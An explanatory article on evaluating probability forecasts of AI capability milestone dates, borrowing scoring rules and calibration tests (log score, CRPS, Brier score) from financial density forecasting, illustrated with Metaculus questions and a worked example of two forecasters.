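# Scoring rules and calibration tests for forecasts of AI capability milestones, taken from the evaluation of financial return forecasts

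## What a density forecast is, for a return and for a milestone date

A density forecast is a full probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. A prediction that a share index will rise 0.1% tomorrow is a point forecast; a density forecast also gives the likelihood of every other rise or fall. Banks need this detail to prepare for bad days, because they have to know how large their losses could be and how often to expect them. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) described financial risk management as a business of supplying densities for future portfolio values. They also complained that economists had written very little about evaluating densities, compared with a great deal about point forecasts. Statisticians and econometricians have since developed scoring formulas and calibration tests for density forecasts.

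Forecasts of AI progress often take the same form. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, users spread probability over the dates on which AI might first reach a capability milestone, such as a given score on a test. A distribution over dates is mathematically much like a distribution over returns, so the same formulas apply. It is harder to tell whether the results mean much, because a milestone happens only once, while a market produces a new return every trading day.

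### Density, F and the survival function

A forecaster might describe a share index's return from one day's close to the next with a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The height of the curve is the density. The probability that the return falls in a given range is the area under the curve over that range, and the total area is 1. The area between −1% and +1% is about 0.68, so this forecaster gives the index about a 68% chance of moving by less than 1% either way. Unlike a probability, the density depends on the units. The same forecast peaks at about 0.40 if returns are in percentage points and at about 40 if they are written as fractions (0.01 for 1%).

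The cumulative distribution function, F, is the running total of that area from the left, so F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. For the bell curve, F(−2%) is about 0.023, so the chance of losing 2% or more is roughly 1 in 44. The median is the value at which F reaches 0.5, and the lower and upper quartiles are the values at which it reaches 0.25 and 0.75. The interquartile range runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile and holds the middle half of the probability.

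For a milestone date, F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by t. The survival function, 1 − F(t), is the probability that it has not. The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where the function gives the probability that a patient is still alive after t years.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) provides a real example of a density over dates. "Weakly general" is the platform's label for a system that clears a fixed set of capability thresholds. In a reading from some time after mid-May 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median was 3 September 2027 and the quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The distribution is skewed toward later dates: the quarter of the probability just before the median spans a little over eleven months, while the quarter just after it spans almost 26. This skew is common in forecasts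 of dates, because there is a limit to how early a milestone can arrive but not to how late.

In an older forecast on the same question, the crowd put 2.3% on dates after 2200, a bin that also has to include the chance that no such system ever appears. A distribution with some probability on "very late or never" has no usable mean, which is one reason to quote medians for dates.

Unlike a forecast of tomorrow's return, a density over dates also needs upkeep as time passes. Suppose someone held exactly the 2026 density above and was sure, once 23 September 2026 had gone by, that no system had yet qualified. The first quarter of the probability is then dead, and the remaining three quarters have to stretch to fill the whole. The general rule for a later date t, given no arrival by date s, is

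(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

If s is the lower quartile and the milestone has not arrived by then, the chance of arrival by 1 November 2029 falls from 75% to (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or 67%. The whole forecast moves later, although the forecaster has learned only that the milestone did not arrive by s.

### Date questions, level questions and deadlines

The weakly general AI question is a date question, in which forecasters predict when a fixed threshold will be reached. In a level question, they predict a value for a fixed date. For example, Metaculus has a question on the highest score that AI will achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 755 forecasters gave a median of 96.5 with quartiles of 94.4 and 98.3. The simplest questions fix both the threshold and the date and have a yes-or-no answer. On one of these, the Metaculus crowd gave a 98% probability that an AI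 system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030.

A date distribution answers every yes/no question about the same milestone, because the probability of "yes, by t" is F(t). By the quartiles above, a weakly general system has a 50% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027 and a 75% chance by 1 November 2029. The probability of arrival between two dates is the difference between their values of F, which here is 25%. A yes/no forecast, in turn, gives only one point of F. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50% chance before 2029 to a "Superhuman AI Researcher". (That is roughly AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI.) His forecast puts the median at the end of 2028 but doesn't determine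 the rest of F. Similarly, 98% before 2030 is compatible with either near-certainty by 2027 or a cluster of probability in late 2029.

Level forecasts can also be converted into deadline forecasts, provided the measure is a record that can only rise. The best score so far is at least x on a given date if and only if AI has reached x by that date. So the upper half of a level forecast for ARC-AGI-2 also gives a 50% chance that AI reaches 96.5 before 2027 and a 25% chance that it reaches 98.3 by then. A level question gives the chances of reaching many thresholds by one deadline, while a date question gives the chances of reaching one threshold by many deadlines. The equivalence doesn't hold for a quantity that can fall again, such as a company's revenue, so the question's writer has to specify whether a brief peak counts.

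Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, makes this conversion informally. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026, so the level error for the end of 2026 is at least 62 percentage points. Todd also expresses the miss as a date error, "more than three years early". A reader who saw only one of these figures might judge the size of the miss quite differently from a reader who saw only the other.

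The arithmetic is exact, but people's answers do not follow it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, note that the framing of a question can shift estimated dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. Asking for a year and asking for the probability by a given year may therefore produce different distributions from the same respondents. It seems safest to score a forecast in the form the forecaster gave it, and to treat converted forecasts with some caution.

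Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. If a government or the industry did so, a late arrival would be little evidence of whether the forecast was good.

### Ana and Ben

In an invented example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each give an exponential distribution for the waiting time, in years from today, until the same milestone. Ana's distribution has a mean of 4 years and Ben's has a mean of 12. The milestone arrives after 3 years.

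For an exponential distribution with mean m, the density at time t is (1/m)e^(−t/m), the survival function is e^(−t/m), and F(t) is 1 − e^(−t/m). Using this distribution means assuming that the chance of arrival in the next short stretch of time, given no arrival so far, never changes. The rate is 1/4 per year for Ana and 1/12 for Ben. AI progress surely does not work like that, since a milestone usually gets closer as systems improve. The exponential tail is also thinner than the one on Metaculus, and Ben's forecast gives a wait of more than 170 years less than one chance in a million. The exponential is still useful because every calculation can be done on a pocket calculator.

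| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 4 years | 12 years |
| Median wait | 2.8 years | 8.3 years |
| Interquartile range | 1.2 to 5.5 years | 3.5 to 16.6 years |
| Probability of arrival within 2 years | 39% | 15% |
| Probability of arrival within 3 years | 53% | 22% |
| Probability of arrival within 5 years | 71% | 34% |
| Probability of arrival within 10 years | 92% | 57% |
| Density at 3 years | 0.118 per year | 0.065 per year |

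Ana's median is well below her mean, because the small chance of a very long wait raises the mean. The mode, where the density is highest, is the very first moment for both forecasters. With lopsided distributions like these, "Ana expects it in year X" could refer to the mean, the median or the mode. The same ambiguity arises with AI forecasts. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, showed its authors' modal forecast, and that their mode came earlier than their median.

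Ana looks like the better forecaster. She put nearly twice as much density on the actual date, and her median missed by about three months, against more than five years for Ben. Yet Ben gave the milestone a 22% chance of arriving by then, and events with a 22% chance are common. If someone had asked them only whether the milestone would arrive within two years, the answer would have been no, and Ben's 15% would have scored better than Ana's 39%. With a five-year deadline, the answer would have been yes, and Ana would have scored much better. Because a single deadline can favour either of them, there is good reason to ask for the whole distribution.

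### Calibration, sharpness and the supply of outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If they give a 20% chance to each of many events, about a fifth of those events should happen. For density forecasts, the match should hold at every level, so about a quarter of outcomes should fall below the forecasts' lower quartiles, half below their medians, and so on. Diebold and colleagues give this as a reason to evaluate the whole density. Checking a forecaster's 90% intervals shows whether they contain the right share of outcomes, but does not test the 50% intervals.

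Sharpness is how narrow a distribution is, regardless of the outcome. Ana's interquartile range is 4.4 years wide and Ben's is 13.2, so Ana's forecast is sharper. Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough by itself. A forecaster who issues the same long-run distribution of returns every morning can be well calibrated over a decade, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell a calm week from a crash. Naming a single day for a milestone makes a forecast as sharp as possible, but it will almost certainly be wrong.

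Measuring sharpness requires only the forecast, but checking calibration also requires outcomes, and this is where forecasts of returns and of milestone dates differ. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 observations from a model whose settings they chose to resemble asset returns, then forecast the second half one step at a time. This produced 4,000 densities, each with its own outcome, equivalent to about sixteen years of trading days. Real markets supply an outcome every trading day for each share and currency, so a forecaster who is overconfident about returns will soon see too many outcomes in the tails.

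Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) is a date question about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. It opened in July 2024 and drew four forecasters. Their combined median was 8 July 2026 and their lower quartile was 27 June 2025. The platform resolved the question to 20 December 2024, six months before the lower quartile. The forecast was too late, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees an outcome before the lower quartile one time in four. Because the question has only one outcome, nobody can tell from it alone whether the forecasters were badly calibrated or unlucky.

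More forecasters would not have helped much with that. The roughly 1,800 people on the weakly general AI question are all forecasting the same event, so their number may improve the forecast but does not add outcomes to test it against. Revisions don't add outcomes either, because each one is about the same milestone, whereas a daily return forecast is about a new return each day. An earlier reading on Metaculus had the median at 23 June 2028, almost ten months later than the 2026 figure given above, and the platform has many such readings going back to January 2020. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting for artificial general intelligence. Many milestones also have not been reached by the time someone wants to score the forecasts, and people can disagree over whether one has been reached, which seldom happens with closing prices.

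### Scores as losses

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. All scores from here on are losses, so lower is better, and a note marks any source that uses the opposite sign.

Diebold and colleagues prove that no score can rank two wrong densities in a way that suits every user. In their example, the truth is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One forecast has the right centre but is twice as wide as it should be, and the other has the right width but is centred on 1. The wide forecast is better for someone whose decision depends on the average outcome, while the off-centre one is better for someone whose decision depends on the average squared outcome, as it might for a seller of insurance against large moves. Only a forecast that matches the true distribution is best for both of them, at least among forecasts that draw on the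 same information. Ana and Ben are presumably both wrong about the true distribution, so which of them scores better can depend on which errors the score penalizes most.

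## The log score

The log score depends on a single number, the density that a forecast gave to the outcome. If the forecast density is f and the outcome is y, the loss is

−log f(y),

using natural logarithms. A high density at the outcome gives a low loss. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the score in 1952, and meteorologists also know it as the ignorance score.

When the milestone arrived after 3 years, Ana's density was 0.118 per year and Ben's was 0.065, so Ana's loss is 2.14 and Ben's is 2.73. The loss for an exponential forecast with mean m is ln m + y/m. The ln m term penalizes vagueness, since a forecast spread over many years has little density in any one of them, and it is 1.10 higher for Ben. The y/m term penalizes a wait y that is long relative to the forecast mean, and it is 0.50 lower for Ben. Ana's total loss is therefore 0.60 lower than Ben's.

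### Why an honest report is best

Suppose a forecaster believes the density p but reports q. By their own lights, the expected loss is the average of −log q(y), weighted by p(y). An honest report would have an expected loss equal to the average of −log p(y). The excess from misreporting is therefore

D(p, q) = ∫ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) dy,

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. To see that it is never negative, take the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x and is an equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y) gives

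−D(p, q) = ∫ p(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ) dy ≤ ∫ ( q(y) − p(y) ) dy ≤ 0,

where the integrals run over the values that p allows. There p has a total area of 1 and q has at most 1, so the last step holds. The excess is zero only if q and p are the same density, and so the log score is strictly proper.

For two exponential forecasts, with believed mean a and reported mean b, the divergence is ln(b/a) + a/b − 1. Ana expects to lose an extra 0.43 if she believes her own mean of 4 years but reports Ben's 12, while Ben expects to lose an extra 0.90 if he believes his 12 but reports her 4. The divergence is asymmetric, and here the expected extra loss is larger when the reported forecast is too short and too narrow than when it is too long and too wide.

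The logarithm is essential. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the "linear score", which rewards forecasters with the density itself, is improper. (Higher scores are better throughout that paper.) Under the linear score, Ana's honest forecast has an expected reward of 0.125. If she instead claimed that the milestone was certain to arrive within a year, with every date in that year equally likely, her expected reward would be 0.221, although she believes there is only a 22% chance of it arriving that soon.

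### Why return forecasters use it

Forecasters of returns usually assume that all their models are wrong to some degree and look for the least wrong. They can't measure any model's divergence from the true density, because nobody knows the true density. But Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, point out that the unknown part cancels when two models are compared:

D(p, q₁) − D(p, q₂) = expected log score of q₁ − expected log score of q₂.

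The average log score over many days estimates the right-hand side. Given enough days, the model with the lowest average loss is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if none of the models contains the true density.

The log score also matches the way econometricians usually fit their models. Multiplying a model's one-day-ahead densities together gives the density it assigned to the whole series of returns. The logarithm of that product is the predictive log-likelihood, which equals the sum of the daily log scores with the sign reversed. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to estimate a model's parameters, therefore chooses the parameters with the lowest total log score on past data. An analyst who then uses the log score on new data is testing the model by the same criterion used to fit it.

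Bao and colleagues applied this to daily returns on the S&P 500 and NASDAQ share indices from 1990 to mid-2003. They combined ten distribution shapes with eight models of how volatility changes over time to make 80 models, and used each to issue 1,700 one-day-ahead densities. On the S&P 500, the usual benchmark (a bell curve with a simple volatility model called GARCH) had an average loss of 1.6437. Replacing the bell curve with a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails, lowered the loss to 1.6288. Keeping the bell curve but letting rises and falls in the index affect later volatility differently lowered it more, to as little as 1.6134. The best model, with an average loss of 1.6030, combined that kind of asymmetry with a mixture of two bell curves, which can be both lopsided and fat-tailed.

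The best model's lead over the benchmark is 0.041 a day, so on a typical day it assigned only about 4% more density to the actual return than the benchmark did. Over 1,700 days, the lead adds up to 69. Ana's lead over Ben is about fifteen times the daily figure, but it comes from a single outcome.

Of the two wrong forecasts in Diebold and colleagues' example, the log score ranks the one that is too wide as closer to the truth (a divergence of 0.32) than the one that is off-centre (0.50), although the off-centre one suits some users better. That may be why financial studies often report several measures. For example, Crisóstomo (2020), in *Estimating real-world probabilities*, judged density forecasts of asset prices by log-likelihood, the continuous ranked probability score and three statistical tests of calibration.

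### Years, days and other changes of scale

The figures of 2.14 and 2.73 depend on measuring time in years. A density per day is a density per year divided by 365.25, so switching to days adds ln 365.25, or 5.90, to each forecaster's loss. Ana then has 8.04 and Ben 8.64, and the difference is still 0.60. Du (2020) proves in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that any smooth one-to-one change of variable, such as from years to the logarithm of years, also leaves the difference unchanged. The change multiplies both forecasters' densities at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

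A log score therefore means little by itself. It can be negative. The bell curve for a share index's daily return has a loss of 0.92 at its peak if returns are in percentage points and −3.69 if they are fractions. Differences are much easier to interpret. A gap of 0.60 means Ana gave the actual date 1.8 times (e^0.60) as much density as Ben did. If Ben had offered odds that were fair by his forecast, and Ana had spread all her money over the possible dates in proportion to hers, she would have ended up with 1.8 times her stake. Many authors use base-2 logarithms and give the gap in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Ana's lead is 0.86 bits.

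Only differences between losses carry over, so average losses are comparable only between people who forecast the same questions. Metaculus therefore publishes relative scores. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution, and its Peer score compares it with other users' forecasts on the same question.

### Only the density at the outcome counts

The log score depends only on the probability or density a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, a property statisticians call locality. For continuous outcomes, it is essentially the only proper score with this property. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) credits this result to a 1979 paper by José Bernardo.

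Suppose the loss is a smooth function s of the density at the outcome, and a forecaster who honestly reports the density p considers moving a little probability from near one value, a, to near another, b. If honesty is optimal, a small move must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order, which requires p(a)s′(p(a)) = p(b)s′(p(b)). This must hold for every pair of values and every belief, so z·s′(z) must be the same constant for all z, and s must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. The loss can also include a term that depends only on the outcome, but that term would be the same for every forecaster.

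The word "essentially" also allows for scores that use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome as well as its height. Some of these are proper, and the best known is the Hyvärinen score. It can't usefully compare Ana's and Ben's forecasts. By the formula in Ehm and Gneiting, an exponential forecast gets a loss of 1/m² whatever the outcome, so Ben would always win. Their proof that the score is proper covers only smooth densities that are positive along the whole number line, so it doesn't apply to waiting times, which can't be negative.

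The case for locality is that a forecaster should be judged only on the probability they gave to what happened, not on how they divided the rest among other outcomes. Du adds the practical argument that the common alternatives can all give the better score to a forecast that put less density on the outcome, even a hundred times less, because they reward other features of the forecast distribution's shape.

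The argument against the log score is that it gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance to 2027, spread evenly over the year. The first puts the remaining 90% on 2028, and the second puts it on the 2050s. If the milestone arrives in June 2027, both have a density of 0.1 per year and a loss of 2.30, although most people would say the first was nearly right and the second was badly wrong. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's defence of locality "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have long preferred scores sensitive to distance.

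The log score uses only the forecast density at the realized outcome, which matters more when there are few outcomes. Across 1,700 trading days, returns fall in all parts of the forecast distributions, so misplaced probability eventually worsens the average score. A milestone has only one date, so the score tests the density at that point and leaves the rest of the distribution unchecked.

### Unbounded losses

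The loss grows without limit as the density at the outcome approaches zero. If a forecaster gives an outcome zero density and it happens, their average loss is infinite, however good their other forecasts are. Large finite losses can also dominate the average. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a 10% fall in a share index gives a log loss of 51, about the same as 36 ordinary days combined.

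The same arithmetic applies to yes/no questions. In its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus warns that going from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. Metaculus still chose log scores because one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, object that the log score's penalty can be harsh however close the forecast was overall. But they also report that no proper score can reliably assess tails, because for any distribution there is another with a different kind of tail and almost the same expected score. With the log score, for example, moving 1% of the probability into a broad tail worsens a forecaster's score by at most 0.01 when the outcome falls elsewhere.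 A bad tail therefore hardly affects a forecaster's average until an outcome lands there, when it can dominate the average. With only a handful of resolved milestones, a bad tail will tend to have either almost no effect on the average or an overwhelming one.

Metaculus caps the log score's loss at about 4.6, in the platform's units, by adding a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast. This makes the score slightly improper, because a forecaster who knows about the addition does best to submit tails a little thinner than they believe are right.

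### When software or an analyst draws the tail

A model of returns specifies a density for every possible outcome, but people who forecast AI milestones seldom do. They drag sliders until a curve looks about right, or they give three quantiles and someone else fits a curve. The log score then depends on a density that the forecaster may never have considered.

Suppose Ana had stated only her lower quartile, median and upper quartile, about 1.2, 2.8 and 5.5 years. Many curves pass through those points. The table gives her loss for four ways of drawing the curve above the median, all with the same upper quartile.

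| Curve above the median | Loss if the milestone arrives after 3 years | Loss if it arrives after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal (a bell curve in the logarithm of time) | 2.05 | 5.79 |
| Exponential | 2.14 | 6.39 |
| Bell curve | 2.33 | 11.11 |
| Flat between quantiles, ending at 10 years | 2.41 | infinite |

If the milestone arrives after 20 years, the score depends mostly on the choice of curve, which Ana did not specify. Even at 3 years, close to her median, that choice changes her loss by 0.36, more than half of her lead over Ben.

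*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) describes the same weakness in forecasts that consist of simulated outcomes. An analyst has to smooth the simulations into a density to compute a log score, and when the real outcome falls in the tail, the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. Forecasters who simulate many possible futures for AI and publish the resulting dates face this problem too.

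The early tail matters as much as the late one. On the Metaculus question about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the milestone arrived before the crowd's lower quartile. The crowd had placed a quarter of its probability before that quartile, and the shape of its curve determines how much of that quarter lay near the actual date.

Sharp spikes cause the opposite problem. Gneiting and Raftery recount that the log score encouraged entrants in a 2005 forecasting competition to place artificially high densities on particular values, because the outcomes could take only those values. A milestone tied to an annual contest can likewise arrive on only one or two days a year. Narrowing a spike on one of those days lowers the loss without limit if the milestone arrives then. The organizers of a forecasting contest can avoid this by scoring a probability for each possible date instead of a density.

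Where forecasters supplied only quantiles, an analyst can at least choose the fitting method before the outcome is known and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable curves. It does here if Ben's curve is kept exponential. With any of the four curves for Ana, she beats him at 3 years and he beats her at 20 years, when his loss is 4.15. However, his margin at 20 years ranges from 1.6 to infinity depending on her curve, and the size of the margin affects an average over several milestones.

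## The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole forecast distribution, so it can distinguish forecasts that were close to the outcome from those that were far off. The two forecasters who gave 10% to 2027 had equal log losses when the milestone arrived in mid-2027. The one who put the other 90% on 2028 has a CRPS of 0.7 years, while the one who put it on the 2050s has a CRPS of 20.9 years.

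For a forecast with cumulative distribution function F and an outcome y,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For a milestone date, this is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the day the milestone arrives. CRPS squares the gap between F and the step at each date and adds up the squares over all dates. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the score to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler.

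### A Brier score for every deadline

The Brier score is a squared error for yes/no questions. A forecaster who gives "yes" a probability p loses (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. For the question "will the milestone arrive by date x?", the forecast probability is F(x), so the Brier score is the squared gap inside the integral. CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline, with equal weight on each year.

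Here are four of those deadlines for Ana and Ben, whose milestone arrived after 3 years.

| Deadline | Arrived by then? | Ana's probability | Ana's Brier score | Ben's probability | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | no | 39% | 0.155 | 15% | 0.024 |
| 5 years | yes | 71% | 0.082 | 34% | 0.435 |
| 10 years | yes | 92% | 0.007 | 57% | 0.189 |
| 20 years | yes | 99% | 0.000 | 81% | 0.036 |

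Over all deadlines, Ana's CRPS is 0.78 years and Ben's is 3.69. Ben does better on the deadlines before the milestone arrived, which contribute 0.05 to his total and 0.33 to Ana's, but worse on the later ones, which contribute 3.64 to his and 0.45 to hers. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recommend plotting the average Brier score against the threshold, because the area under that curve is the average CRPS and its shape shows at which thresholds a forecaster did badly.

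The Brier scores also explain why honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution G but reports F. For a deadline x, the expected Brier score is

(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)),

and only the first term depends on the report. Misreporting therefore adds ∫ (F − G)² dx to the expected CRPS, which is zero only if F and G are the same. Jordan and colleagues note that strict propriety requires distributions with a finite mean. (A forecast with any probability on "never" gets an infinite CRPS, a problem that comes up again with unreached milestones.)

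For exponential forecasts with means a and b, the expected penalty is (a − b)²/(2(a + b)). Ana and Ben each expect a penalty of 2 years for reporting the other's forecast. Under the log score, Ben's expected penalty was about twice Ana's.

### Distance from the outcome, less a credit for spread

CRPS has a second form that is often easier to work with. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, then

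CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average over draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is a credit for admitting uncertainty.

To show that the two forms agree, let o be the step 1{y ≤ x}. The expected distance between X and y is the integral over x of the probability that x lies between them. A date x lies between them if exactly one of X and y has come by x, which has probability F(1 − o) + (1 − F)o. By the same reasoning, x lies between X and X′ with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second probability from the first gives F² − 2Fo + o. Since o is always 0 or 1, o² = o, and the expression equals (F − o)².

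For Ana, the average distance is 2.78 years and the credit is 2, which again gives 0.78. For Ben, they are 9.69 and 6, which gives 3.69. His forecast gets a larger credit than Ana's, but its average distance from the outcome exceeds hers by even more.

A point forecast has no spread, so the credit is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error. Single-date forecasts can therefore be scored on the same scale as full distributions. If Ana had named only her median, she would have scored 0.23 years, which is better than the 0.78 she got with her full distribution. That would have been luck, because beforehand she expected to score 2 years with the full distribution and 2.77 with the median alone.

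Jordan and colleagues list closed forms for many common distributions. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For an exponential distribution with mean m,

CRPS = y − 2mF(y) + m/2.

For simulated forecasts, the two averages in the second form can be computed directly from the simulated dates, without a formula or smoothing. For forecasters who give only quantiles, the weighted interval score is a close approximation, described in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023). A quantile q at level τ has a loss of 2τ(y − q) if the outcome y is later than q and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is earlier, and the score is the average loss over the quantiles. From their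 quartiles and medians alone, Ana would score 0.81 and Ben 4.27, fairly close to the full values.

CRPS is also much less sensitive than the log score to the curve chosen for a forecast's tail. Across the four curves that fit Ana's stated quartiles, her CRPS is between 0.76 and 0.81 if the milestone arrives after 3 years. If it arrives after 20 years, her CRPS is between 13.5 and 14.8 and Ben's is 6.5, so he wins by 7 to 8 years. His margin under the log score ranged from 1.6 to infinity.

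### Years, index points and returns

CRPS has the same units as the outcome. Switching from years to days multiplies every score by 365.25 and does not change the rankings, but averaging over outcomes of different sizes gives the larger ones more weight. A forecaster who believes an exponential distribution with mean m expects a CRPS of m/2, which is half a year for a milestone about 1 year away and 10 years for one about 20 years away. The distant milestone therefore counts as much as twenty near ones, even for a forecaster who is right about all of them.

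Bolin and Wallin (2019) prove in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* that, in general, the CRPS penalty for an error of a given relative size grows in proportion to the spread of the outcome. In one of their examples, a model predicts pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, and leaving out the 20 or so busiest halves the average CRPS. They also simulated 500 series of 600 observations each, with volatility that rose and fell as it does in financial markets. The true model beat slightly wrong ones considerably more often on the log score than on CRPS, because a few volatile periods dominated the CRPS average.

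Analysts of asset prices face a similar problem when they choose whether to score index points or returns. Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, compared 15 ways of forecasting Spain's IBEX 35 index over 254 months. Futures on the index ranged from 1,882 to 15,945.5 points over that period, so a CRPS of 200 points could be anywhere from about 1% to 11% of the index. They scored returns instead. For simple percentage returns, this is the same as dividing each month's CRPS by the price at the start of the month. The ranking of forecasts within a month stays the same, but months when the index was high no longer get more weight.

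The starting price is a safe divisor because forecasters know it when they make the forecast. Bosse and colleagues warn that dividing by the eventual outcome or transforming the finished scores can make the scores improper. In their simulated example, taking the logarithm of the finished scores made overconfident models look best. Crisóstomo and Couso took the square root of each month's score before averaging, so their figures aren't plain CRPS and may not be proper.

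Milestone dates have no starting price. One could divide by a typical wait fixed in advance, such as the median of an older forecast. Bolin and Wallin's own solution is a "scaled CRPS", which as a loss is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

It is strictly proper, and Ana leads by 0.66 on it, close to her lead of 0.60 on the log score. But it can't score point forecasts, and Bosse and colleagues object that it lacks a simple interpretation.

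### Scoring the logarithm of the wait

Bosse and colleagues favour taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome, then computing CRPS as usual. The score stays proper and measures relative error, so predicting 2 years when the answer is 1 gets the same score as predicting 20 when the answer is 10. For milestones, the transform should apply to the wait since the forecast, because the logarithm of a calendar year is almost linear over any period of interest. A forecaster who gives the wait an exponential distribution then expects a CRPS of 0.69 whatever the mean, so near and distant milestones have equal weight.

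This can change who wins, even on one milestone. Suppose that Ana and Ben's milestone had arrived after 6 years instead of 3.

| Score if the milestone arrives after 6 years | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in years | 1.79 | 2.56 |
| CRPS in log-time | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Log score (time in years) | 2.89 | 2.98 |

CRPS ranks Ana ahead of Ben when the wait is measured in years, but behind him when it is measured in log-time. She had given a 22% chance to a wait of less than a year, while Ben had given it only 8%. In years, those short waits are less than twice as far from the outcome as her median is. In log-time, they are more than twice as far, and the shortest are many times further. The log score puts Ana ahead by 0.10 on either scale, because changing the variable never alters a difference in log scores. Du counts such reversals against CRPS, on the grounds that both versions of a forecast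 contain the same information.

Bosse and colleagues tested log-scale scoring on seven models that predicted COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. The models' order mostly stayed the same for single forecasts, but their relative standing in the average scores changed considerably, although the combined forecast that the organizers recommended came first either way. The log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low, and less for overshooting a peak.

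On a log scale, a wait of one day instead of one month counts as a thirtyfold error, which hardly anyone would want for a forecast of AI progress. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every wait before taking the logarithm. This makes little difference to waits more than about five times as long as the constant.

Whether to score in years or log-time depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Bolin and Wallin note that scale dependence is sometimes desirable. For example, when forecasting disease in counties of different sizes, weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. A funder who pays for each year of delay has a similar reason to score in years. Someone comparing forecasters' judgement probably doesn't want one distant milestone to decide the result, so log-time is the better choice for them. Evaluators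 should choose the scale before the outcomes are known.

### When CRPS and the log score disagree

Suppose a milestone arrives at the start of 2028. One forecast is a bell curve centred on the start of 2027 with a standard deviation of 0.25 years. The other is centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years.

| | Centre 2027.0, s.d. 0.25 | Centre 2030, s.d. 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the outcome | 1.00 years | 2.91 years |
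| Credit for spread | 0.14 years | 1.69 years |
| CRPS | 0.86 years | 1.21 years |
| Log score | 7.53 | 2.24 |

The first forecast scores better on CRPS, and the second scores much better on the log score. The first gave about a 1 in 30,000 chance of arrival in 2028 or later. The second gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2028, and its density at the outcome was about 200 times higher. The first does better on CRPS because it was only a year off, while most of the second forecast's probability lay much further from the outcome. If the milestone had arrived three months later, the second would have narrowly won on CRPS too.

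The two scores penalize overconfidence very differently. Du compares two forecasts of an outcome that follows a standard bell curve, one too wide by some factor and the other too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast has the better expected log score, and the narrow one has the better expected CRPS. With a factor of four and time in years, the narrow forecast's CRPS is on average 0.12 years worse than a correct forecast's, and the wide one's is 0.47 years worse. In log score, the narrow forecast is worse by 6.1 and the wide one by only 0.9. A forecaster whose date forecasts are all four times too narrow can therefore stay near the top of a CRPS ranking. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also finds the log score good at exposing forecasts that understate uncertainty.

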